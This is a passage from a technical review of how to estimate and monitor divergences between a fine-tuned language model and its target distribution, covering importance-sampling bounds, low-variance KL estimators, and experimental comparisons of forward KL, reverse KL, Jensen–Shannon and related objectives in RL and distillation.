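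These bounds hold on average. In a single batch, the lower bound can be too high or the upper bound too low, but the probability that a bound is off by more than b in that direction is at most e^(−b), or 5% for b = 3.

For long texts, ordinary importance sampling leaves the bounds far apart. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, tighten them by correcting the samples during generation. Sequential Monte Carlo extends K partial texts by one token at a time, weights them, and then resamples, which duplicates promising texts and drops others. To judge a partial text, it uses a twist function ψ, a learned estimate of how much target weight its continuations will have. The weight for adding token xₜ is

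(a(xₜ | x₍<t₎)/q(xₜ | x₍<t₎))·(ψₜ/ψₜ₋₁)

At the last token, the factor P/a for the complete text replaces ψₜ. Multiplying the average weights from all the steps gives an unbiased estimate of Z even if the twist functions are poor, although its variance may then be large. With exact twist functions, partial texts appear in the same proportions as under the target, so few runs are wasted on openings that are unlikely under the target.

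Zhao and colleagues derive an upper bound of the same kind from runs that include an exact target sample. They use the two bounds to estimate the KL in both directions, and propose this as a test for policies that have dropped part of the target. Such policies typically have a large forward KL and a moderate reverse KL. The test depends on where the exact samples fall. In the example, one exact sample has a 50% chance of missing C, but ten have only a 0.1% chance of all missing it.

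### The variance of log(P/π)

A simpler monitor is the variance of log(P/π), which the developer can calculate in every batch without Z. It equals the variance of log w because log w and log(P/π) differ only by the constant log Z. If the variance is zero, P/π has the same value for all texts in the batch. For the reverse KL, its square root is also the standard deviation of the pseudo-reward, which Go and colleagues track during training.

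Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models*, proved that half of such a variance approximates the KL between two nearby distributions in either direction. Applied to the policy and the target, the proof starts from the fact that w averages to 1. With δ = log w, this means

1 = E_π[e^δ] ≈ 1 + E_π[δ] + ½·E_π[δ²]

The average of δ is therefore about −½·E_π[δ²]. The reverse KL is −E_π[δ], or about ½·E_π[δ²]. The forward KL is E_π[e^δ·δ] ≈ E_π[δ] + E_π[δ²], which is also about ½·E_π[δ²]. Because the average of δ is of second order, E_π[δ²] equals the variance of δ up to higher-order terms.

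For a policy with probabilities 0.36, 0.15 and 0.49, half the variance and both KLs are all 0.00024. For the original example policy, half the variance is 0.23, well below the two KLs of 0.382 and 0.519.

The theorem assumes that both distributions allow the same texts and that the log-ratio is small for every text. To use it as a monitor, the developer also needs a representative batch. Each of these conditions can fail:

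- A filtered target rules out texts that the policy still produces, and log P is then minus infinity.
- The log-ratio may be large for a few texts. For the policy with a probability of 0.001 for C, the exact variance gives 0.024, while the true KLs are 0.685 and 2.76. The error can also go the other way. If 1% of the policy's texts have log w = −46 and the rest match the target's proportions, the reverse KL is 0.45 but half the variance is 10.5.
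- A batch may miss part of the target. The batch of seven A's and two B's gives 0.014, about as misleading as the KL estimates.

Yu and colleagues call the variance a local proxy rather than an exact KL estimate. They use it to compare a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over many steps, with a fixed reference model. The probability such a model assigns to a text is hard to compute, so they estimate log-probabilities from a lower bound and divide the difference by the response length. The estimation adds noise, and the division puts the result on a different scale from the KL between whole texts.

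In training on Sudoku puzzles, a correction pulled the log-ratios towards values implied by the reward. The variance of the log-ratios was large without the correction and smallest with a moderate correction, which also earned the highest reward. A much stronger correction also reduced the variance but led to worse rewards, so a lower variance did not always mean a better policy.

The samples need not come from either distribution. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) approximates twice the KL between language models by the variance of their log-ratio over a fixed collection of prompts and responses. A fixed collection would be convenient for comparing checkpoints with a target, because every checkpoint is scored on the same texts. The paper first raises the lowest 2% of log-likelihoods to a threshold, which stabilizes the variance. But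 if a policy no longer covers part of the target, the most extreme values may be the ones that matter.

The relation is exact at any distance for two normal distributions with the same covariance, as *Flow-DPPO* (2026) derives for image-generation models. The log-ratio then has a standard deviation of √(2·KL), which is 1 when the KL is 0.5. A single log-ratio is therefore a noisy estimate of a small KL. At a KL of 0.0002, the standard deviation is 0.02, a hundred times the KL.

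### Lower-variance estimates near the target

John Schulman's 2020 note on approximating the KL made three estimators of the reverse KL popular, usually called k1, k2 and k3. For a sample from the policy, they are

k1 = −log w, k2 = ½·(log w)², k3 = w − 1 − log w

The discussion of automatic differentiation included k1, k2 and k3 without naming them. k1 and k3 are unbiased, while k2 is biased but, like half the variance, becomes accurate close to the target. k2 and k3 are never negative and do not rely on positive and negative terms cancelling between texts.

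Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *JustOPD*, explain the advantage of k3 as a case of a centred generator. They study on-policy distillation, in which a student model trains on its own texts to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. For a divergence written as E_π[g(w)], the centred generator is

g̃(w) = g(w) − g′(1)·(w − 1)

The subtracted term averages to zero, so subtracting it doesn't change the divergence. For the reverse KL, −log w becomes k3, and for the forward KL, w·log w becomes w·log w − w + 1. The Jensen–Shannon formula in the first table is already centred.

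Near the target, the value of an uncentred generator is mostly a multiple of w − 1, which averages to zero and adds only noise. If no ratio differs from 1 by more than γ, the divergence is of order γ² and the noise is of order γ, so the noise-to-signal ratio grows like 1/γ as the policy improves. Centring removes the first-order term, which makes the noise order γ² as well and keeps the ratio bounded. It changes the pseudo-reward only by a constant, so it affects training in the same way as a baseline.

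For the policy with probabilities 0.36, 0.15 and 0.49, measuring the reverse KL to within 10% takes about 830,000 samples with k1 and about 30 with k3. k3 is also much less sensitive to errors in Z. If the estimate of Z is too high by a factor of c = 1.01, k1 is off by 0.01, about 40 times the true divergence, while k3 is off by 1/c − 1 + log c, or about 0.00005. If Z is estimated from the batch itself, the ratios average to exactly 1, so the averages of k1 and k3 are identical.

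Centring can make the estimate worse when the policy is further from the target. For the original example policy, the standard deviations are 0.68 for k1 and 0.67 for k3. Once the policy has almost lost C, they are 0.22 for k1 and 15.6 for k3, because k3 contains w and w(C) = 500. With the correct Z and a batch without C, k1 gives 0.69 and k3 gives 0.19, while the true value is 0.685. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that every ratio is close to 1. If a reliable value of Z is available from a separate source, k1 is therefore better for detecting lost parts of the target, and k3 is better for tracking the last stage of convergence.

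The same correction works for samples from another distribution q. The reverse KL is then the average of (π/q)·k3 under q, and every term is again non-negative. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) uses related corrections to estimate a KL from samples of two different distributions.

An estimator can have an accurate value but the wrong gradient, as the earlier analysis of automatic differentiation showed. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) multiply k3 by π/stop(π) so that it can be used as a loss. This factor always equals 1, so the value doesn't change, but its derivative accounts for how changes in π affect the sampling frequency. Plain k3 is enough for monitoring, which uses only the value.

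### Exact sums over the likeliest tokens

When the target is a language model, the developer can sum over all possible next tokens instead of using only the sampled one. Given the text so far, the reverse KL at each position is the sum over the vocabulary of π(j)·log(π(j)/π_ref(j)). Adding these sums over positions and averaging over texts sampled from the policy gives an estimate of the KL between whole texts, whose only remaining randomness comes from which prefixes are sampled.

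Storing the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every position takes a lot of memory. Zhang and Ba therefore add up the terms for the k likeliest tokens exactly and sample one more token z from the rest. They divide its contribution by the probability μ(z) of drawing it:

Σ over top k of π(j)·log(π(j)/π_ref(j)) + (π(z)/μ(z))·log(π(z)/π_ref(z))

The estimate is unbiased for any k. Suppose the example's policy and target are models choosing among three possible next tokens, A, B and C. The two most likely tokens under the policy, A and B, contribute 0.543. The only remaining token, C, contributes −0.161, which gives the correct total of 0.382.

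Omitting the sampled token leaves a truncated sum, which is biased. In this example, the truncated sum is too high for the reverse KL and is −0.29 for the forward KL over the same two tokens. For the forward KL, Zhang and Ba use the reference model's top tokens, which here are C and A and give 0.56. With a centred generator, each omitted term is non-negative, so a truncated sum is never too high. Zhang and colleagues describe summing over the teacher's most likely tokens as an option for the forward KL, but used sampled tokens in their experiments to save computation.

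Zhang and Ba simulated the gradient error of these estimators. The estimator with a sampled tail was more accurate than the one using only sampled tokens at every batch size, but it was more accurate than the truncated sum only when the batch was large enough. They suggest keeping the tail when k is small and considering truncation when k is large.

These sums can give an accurate KL between the policy and the base model, but they do not apply directly to a filtered or tilted target, because its next-token probabilities are unknown.

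### Reward, KL from the base model and entropy

Most training runs report the expected reward and KL(π‖a), the divergence of the policy from the base model. For a tilted target, the identity from the start of the report turns them into a distance:

KL(π‖p) = log Z − E_π[r]/β + KL(π‖a)

Without log Z, the developer can see whether the distance is falling but not how much remains. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation (2026)* describes log Z as the upper bound of the KL-penalized objective, up to the factor β. A flat training curve may mean that the policy has reached this bound or is stuck below it.

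Computing both terms from the same texts is better than combining the average reward with a separate, more exact KL from the base model. Near the target, a text with a higher reward also has a higher log(π/a), so the variations in the two terms nearly cancel. With separate estimates, the variation in the reward remains. In the example with β = 1 and a policy that matches the target, the combined quantity is the same for every text, while the reward alone has a standard deviation of 1.1.

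For a filtered target, Khalifa and colleagues' framework gives a related result. For any distribution whose texts all pass the test,

KL(π‖a) = KL(π‖p) + KL(p‖a)

and KL(p‖a) = −log Z. If one base-model text in a thousand passes, the target lies at a distance of 6.9 from the base model. A policy whose texts all pass but whose KL from the base model is 10 is therefore still 3.1 away from the target. An ordinary language model never passes with certainty, so this works only as a calculation on its passing texts.

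Each of the usual metrics, taken alone, can match its value under the target even when the policy differs from the target. In the example, the target has an expected reward of 1.21. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.474, C a probability of 0.526 and B none has the same expected reward, but its forward KL is infinite. A policy that always produces C has an expected reward of 2.30, which is higher than the target's, so a higher reward can mean that training has overshot the target.

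Entropy measures how varied the outputs are, and a sharp fall can be a sign that the policy is narrowing. But entropy doesn't depend on which texts have which probabilities. Swapping the target's probabilities for A and C gives a distribution with the same entropy, 1.00, but a total variation distance of 0.15 from the target. The target's entropy is also usually unknown, and it may be lower than the base model's.

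The success rate can rise while the model moves further from the target. Khalifa and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on their exact samples containing "amazing", with 500 of the texts held out for validation. The loss on the held-out texts estimates the forward KL plus the target's entropy, which is constant, so the loss rises and falls with the distance. It was lowest when about 56% of the model's texts contained the word. Further training raised that share but also the validation loss, because the model had begun to memorize its training texts.

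## What comparisons between divergences have found

Researchers compare divergences by training the same model towards the same target several times, changing only f. The main controlled comparison is in the 2023 paper by Go and colleagues that introduced f-DPG. On most of its tasks, training with the forward KL gave the worst results, even when the results were measured by the forward KL itself. Later tests on larger models also found a trade-off between reward and diversity, but no fixed ranking of the divergences.

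### Thirteen tasks with small models

Go and colleagues compared the forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergences on thirteen tasks. One task targeted sentiment, eight required a particular word (four words, each with a filtered and a tilted target), two set averages over the whole output, and two, summarization and code generation, used prompts. The policy was usually the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and generated texts of 40 tokens. For summarization and code generation, they used small T5 and GPT-Neo models and texts of up to 128 tokens.

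The learning rate and other settings were tuned once, on the forward KL, and reused for the other divergences. This should have favoured the forward KL, so the tuning is unlikely to explain its poor results. The ranking of the other three is less certain, since each might have done better with its own learning rate.

On most tasks, one or a few divergences did best by every measure, including the measures that other divergences directly optimize. The table gives the results for sentiment and for the required words. Self-BLEU measures how many phrases the samples share, so a higher value means less variety. Perplexity is computed with a separate language model, and a lower value means more fluent text.

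| Divergence | Sentiment: entropy | Sentiment: self-BLEU | Sentiment: perplexity | Words: success rate | Words: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 159.1 | 0.62 | 58.9 | 45% | 90.6 |
| Total variation | 157.6 | 0.65 | 59.5 | 60% | 80.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 158.0 | 0.64 | 59.7 | 66% | 79.5 |
| Reverse KL | 151.0 | 0.70 | 53.2 | 60% | 79.5 |

On the sentiment task, training with the reverse KL (in effect, RLHF with a KL penalty) gave the highest reward and by far the lowest reverse KL, but it scored poorly on the other three divergences and moved the policy furthest from the base model. The spread of its pseudo-rewards spiked at the start of training. The policy's texts were fluent but similar to one another. Self-BLEU is better evidence of this similarity than entropy, because the gap in entropy is smaller than the variation reported with each value (8 to 10). Training with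 any of the other three divergences reduced all four measured distances, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

In the experiments with required words, the forward KL did worst on every measured divergence, and its pseudo-rewards varied the most. Diversity hardly differed between the four objectives. The success rates are averages over "amazing", "restaurant", "amusing" and "Wikileaks", and a higher rate does not always mean that a policy is closer to its target. A filtered target has a success rate of 100%, but a tilted target can have a much lower one. With β = 0.1, the tilted targets for the four words contain them in about 96%, 93%, 57% and 15% of texts, or 65% on average. A policy with a higher rate than its tilted target has overshot it. The success rate for the reverse KL can only come from tilted targets, since the reverse KL to a filtered target is infinite.

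In the next task, half of the biographies had to have more female than male pronouns, and all had to contain a word from a science list. All three alternatives did better than the forward KL. The reverse KL did best and came closest to meeting the science requirement, though its output was apparently less varied.

In the other task of this kind, a classifier rated how favourably a text portrays a religious group. GPT-2's texts scored 0.385 on average when they were about Muslims and 0.568 when they were about Christians, and the target distribution raised the average for Muslims to match the one for Christians. Training increased the ratio of the first score to the second from 0.68 to 0.80, averaged over the divergences. If the score for Christians stayed the same, this closed less than half of the gap. As mentioned earlier, total variation converged poorly on this task, with widely varying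 pseudo-rewards.

Training with the Jensen–Shannon divergence brought models closer to the target distribution than training with the forward KL, for both summaries and code. The summaries also became more similar to human-written ones, even though no human-written summaries were used in training.

Go and colleagues repeated the sentiment task with GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to see whether model size changes the comparison. Larger models earned more reward, but the order of the divergences stayed the same. Because they tracked reward and entropy but not distance to the target, the test shows that the trade-off persists in larger models but not whether the ranking by distance does. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

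### Why the forward KL did badly by its own measure

If training with Jensen–Shannon reached a lower forward KL than training with the forward KL itself, the latter had not reached its optimum, since the optimum has the lowest forward KL of any policy in the family. A mismatch between the target and the policy family therefore cannot explain why the forward KL did worse on its own measure. Go and colleagues suspect that the cause is noise in the forward KL's pseudo-rewards.

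A policy with one parameter θ illustrates the noise-free case. Suppose the target is filtered and θ sets only the share z of texts that pass the filter, with z = e^θ/(1 + e^θ). The expected change in θ is then η·z·(1 − z)·D, where η is the learning rate and D is the difference in pseudo-reward between passing and failing texts. For the forward KL, D = 1/z, so the change is η·(1 − z), which is nearly η when almost no text passes. For total variation, D = 1, so at a pass rate of 0.1% the change is a thousand times smaller than for the forward KL.

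With a small step size η, raising the pass rate from 0.1% to 50% takes about 8/η steps with the forward KL, 180/η with Jensen–Shannon and 1,000/η with total variation. Adam rescales the steps, which would remove most of these differences. Either way, the forward KL should not be slower than the other two in this example when the gradients are exact.

Go and colleagues tested the explanation with a target inside the policy family. They took a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it to match the original GPT-2. Both models have the same architecture, so the policy can match the target exactly. The target is also a language model, so Z is 1. Averaged over three runs, the three divergences other than the forward KL brought the policy towards the target quickly and steadily. With the forward KL, the policy improved slowly on three of the measured divergences and got worse on total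 variation. The forward KL's pseudo-rewards again had high variance.

All four divergences have the same optimum here, so different optima cannot be the cause. The experiment supports the noise explanation but does not prove it, because training also follows a different path under each divergence. The trained models regained much of the original GPT-2's ability to summarize news articles, which fine-tuning on film reviews had damaged.

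The reverse KL behaved differently in this experiment than on sentiment. The policy's entropy fell sharply, then recovered as the policy came to cover the rest of the target. Go and colleagues attribute the recovery to the well-specified family, but that may not be the only reason. The runs also lasted 8,000 epochs instead of 1,000 and used smaller batches, and the target was much broader than the steep sentiment target.

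The batch-size experiment mentioned earlier seems to count against the noise explanation. With the tilted target for "amazing", the forward KL still did worse than the other divergences after Go and colleagues increased the batch from 258 to 2,048 texts.

However, the larger batch was still very noisy at the start. With β = 0.1, the effective sample size is about 1/915 of the batch size, so a batch of 2,048 is worth about 2.2 samples from the target, compared with 0.3 for a batch of 258. Using eight times as many texts reduces the standard error by a factor of only 2.8. The result shows that moderately larger batches are not enough, but it leaves open whether the forward KL would still do worse without noise.

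Go and colleagues estimated the distances by importance sampling, so the values may not reflect lost parts of the target. The success rate does not have this problem, and for a filtered target it determines part of the forward KL:

KL(p‖π) = −log z + KL(p‖π_A)

Here π_A is the policy restricted to passing texts and rescaled to sum to one. With a filtered target, success rates of 45% and 66% would contribute 0.80 and 0.42 to the distance, and this difference does not depend on any density ratio. But Korbak and colleagues' final estimates of the distance for required words were above 2, so most of it was probably in the second term, which is much harder to measure.

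The choice of objective should matter little close to the target. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows that the gradients of the forward and reverse KL agree to first order there if the training texts come from the same source. The same holds for Jensen–Shannon once its curvature is scaled to match, but the result does not cover total variation, which is not smooth enough. Any large remaining differences between the smooth divergences would then have to come from noise or step size. The result requires the log-ratio to be small for every token, which a small average KL does not guarantee. The gradients differ most on low-probability tokens, which contribute little to the average.

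A more direct test would train with the forward KL on exact samples from the target, which requires no density ratios. Kruszewski and colleagues note that rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains on base-model texts that pass the filter, minimizes the forward KL to the filtered target in this way. In the film-review experiment, the target is a language model, so developers could sample from it directly. If this training matched training with Jensen–Shannon, noise would account for the gap. If it still lagged, the cause would have to be the objective or the optimizer.

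### Formal proofs with a larger model

Kruszewski and colleagues compared values of α with a 7-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs of up to 1,024 tokens. On 200 theorems, they measured the average success rate of a single attempt and the share of theorems proved at least once in 256 attempts. The table also shows the entropy of the choice of premises (the earlier results a proof relies on). They ran GRPO without a KL penalty.

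| Method | One attempt | 256 attempts | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |

As in the 2023 results, objectives near the reverse KL gave higher success rates and less variety. Fawkes and Hartford's language models showed a similar pattern. Each theorem counts for 0.5 percentage points, so at 256 attempts α = 0.25 leads the base model by only four theorems. Its lead of fourteen theorems over α = 0.999 is more convincing.

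The two methods with the highest success rates, α = 0.999 and GRPO, made many moderately difficult theorems easy, but the models trained with them also failed in all 256 attempts to prove some theorems that the base model could prove. With α = 0.25, this happened for only three theorems. On one theorem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined more closely, all 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO model were identical.

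Unlike in the GPT-2 study, the forward KL worked well. The noise explanation predicts this, because the base model was already much closer to the target. At the start of training, w is 1.8 for a correct proof of a theorem that the base model proves 55% of the time, compared with 1,000 for a text containing "amazing" under the filtered target.

Kruszewski and colleagues also capped w^(1−α) − 1 at 10 and report that training is unstable without the cap for small α, such as 0.5 or less. They estimated Zₛ from the four responses to each theorem. If the code divides each response's ratio by the average of all four, no estimated w can exceed 4, so the cap would never apply. The reported instability would then have to come from a different setup, such as the one with Zₛ measured in advance. In either case, the result for α = 0 is for a bounded version of the forward KL, unlike the unbounded one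 that did badly in 2023.

Kruszewski and colleagues also prove an identity that shows how α changes the objective for a filtered target. For α between 0 and 1,

D_α(π‖p) = (1 − z^α)/(α(1 − α)) + z^α·D_α(π_A‖p)

The first term depends only on the pass rate z, and the second measures how well the passing texts match the target's proportions. As α approaches 0, the decomposition becomes the one given above for the forward KL. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit unless every text passes, while the second stays finite.

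At α = 0.999, each additional percentage point of pass rate lowers the first term by about 10. Suppose the base model proves a theorem in 20% of attempts and one particular proof has a base-model probability of 0.001. A policy that always produces this proof has a second term of about log 200 ≈ 5.3. Losing every other proof therefore raises the objective by about as much as losing half a percentage point of pass rate. A small gain in pass rate can outweigh a large loss of diversity if the policy family cannot achieve both.

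A small example in the paper has three outputs. The first and third are correct and equally likely under the target. An even policy gives the three outputs probabilities of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33. A narrower policy gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so it is correct more often but rarely produces the third output. At α = 0, the even policy has the lower divergence (0.42 compared with 0.57). The narrower policy has the lower divergence at α = 0.5 (0.58 compared with 0.75) and at α = 0.9 (1.33 compared with 3.47). If these were the only two policies available, the choice of α would determine which one was optimal, even with exact gradients.

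The Lean results could therefore reflect different optima, different training paths or both. Kruszewski and colleagues leave this open and suggest raising α gradually during training. If this produced a more diverse model than using a high α throughout, the path would matter, but if the two models were equally diverse, the optimum would be the more likely cause.

### Does the target or the divergence cause the collapse?

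Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning to the divergence, not to the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, instead blame the target. They start from the ratio between two texts under the tilted target:

p(x)/p(y) = (a(x)/a(y))·exp((r(x) − r(y))/β)

With β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the base model's probability ratio between two texts by about 22,000 in favor of the better one. If the rewards are equal, the ratio stays the same for any β, so a correct but unusual solution remains as rare relative to a common correct one as it was before training. An algorithm that reaches this target distribution exactly can therefore produce very uniform output.

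Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that the target gives all good texts the same probability. This requires r(x) + β·log a(x) to be the same for every good text. MARA picks as an anchor a good text that is common under the base model, then increases the reward of the rarer good texts until the condition holds. A text with the same reward as the anchor but 1,000 times rarer needs an extra β·log 1,000, which is only 0.007 at β = 0.001. In experiments with language models and molecule generators, GX-Chen and colleagues report more diverse output with no loss of quality.

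They also tested a penalty that uses the forward KL from the base model. This penalty changes the target itself, as in the earlier example of the wrong KL direction, so it does not produce a forward-KL gradient towards the tilted target. The new target may also be narrow. MARA helped with either penalty, and both failed without it.

These findings do not conflict with the 2023 ranking. Go and colleagues kept the target fixed and changed the divergence, whereas changing the KL penalty in reinforcement learning changes both the target and the divergence. In the sentiment task, all four divergences had the same target, so the target's steepness cannot explain why only the reverse KL led to such uniform texts.

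The shape of the target does not explain the loss of coverage in Lean either. A policy that matched the filtered target would produce every correct proof at least as often as the base model, so it would prove at least as many theorems in 256 attempts. The policy trained with α = 0.999 proved fewer, so it had not reached its target. For GRPO without a KL penalty, by contrast, every policy that always succeeds is optimal, including one that repeats a single proof.

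### Comparisons in distillation

Most comparisons from 2026 involve on-policy distillation, the student–teacher training described earlier. In self-distillation, the teacher is typically the same model with extra information in its prompt. Because the teacher's next-token probabilities are known, these experiments can compare objectives without using Z or the density ratios of whole texts, which avoids the noise that affects the forward KL in f-DPG.

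The results vary widely. *CRISP* (2026) used self-distillation to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3-8B. After training with the reverse KL, the model solved 95.7% of the MATH-500 problems. With the forward KL, it solved only 5.7% and wrote responses close to the 30,000-token limit. Training with the Jensen–Shannon divergence was also stable, but it shortened the responses slightly less than the reverse KL did.

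*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) transferred a model's safe behaviour from languages with plentiful training data to languages with little. On both models and both test sets, attacks succeeded least often with the reverse KL, more often with Jensen–Shannon, and most often with the forward KL. For Qwen3-8B on the MultiJail test, the attack success rates were 10.0%, 10.9% and 12.8% respectively. *EOPSA* (2026), which also applies self-distillation to safety, instead found that the forward KL gave the best average of safety and reasoning performance.

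The ranking of divergences can reverse between two models in the same study. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared them on four sets of competition mathematics problems. For one model, the average scores were 57.9 with the forward KL, 56.6 with Jensen–Shannon and 32.0 with the reverse KL. For another, they were 65.8, 68.0 and 74.2, in the same order.

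Two other papers favour Jensen–Shannon. *DOPD* (2026) got better results with it than with the forward or reverse KL, and notes that this differs from some earlier work. In *Teaching the Way, Not the Answer* (2026), which trains models on text and images, training with the reverse KL produced very large gradients early on, and the reward soon deteriorated. This resembles the early spike in the 2023 sentiment task. The forward KL was steadier but improved the reward less, so the method uses Jensen–Shannon.

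These results support the 2023 paper's suggestion that Jensen–Shannon is a reasonable default, but not its low ranking of the forward KL. Jensen–Shannon came first or second in every comparison above that gives a full order. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Jensen–Shannon lies between the two KL divergences and a compromise often ranks in the middle.

The comparisons also measure task performance rather than distance to a fixed target, and a token-level forward KL on the student's own texts differs from the forward KL between distributions over whole texts. Still, the collapse in *CRISP* shows that a forward-KL objective can fail even when it uses no density ratios of whole texts.

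*DOPD* also tested how much of the vocabulary the loss should include. Performance improved when the loss used the most likely tokens instead of only the sampled one, and improved again with the full vocabulary. Summing over more tokens removes sampling noise, so how the loss is estimated may affect performance even when the target's next-token probabilities are known.
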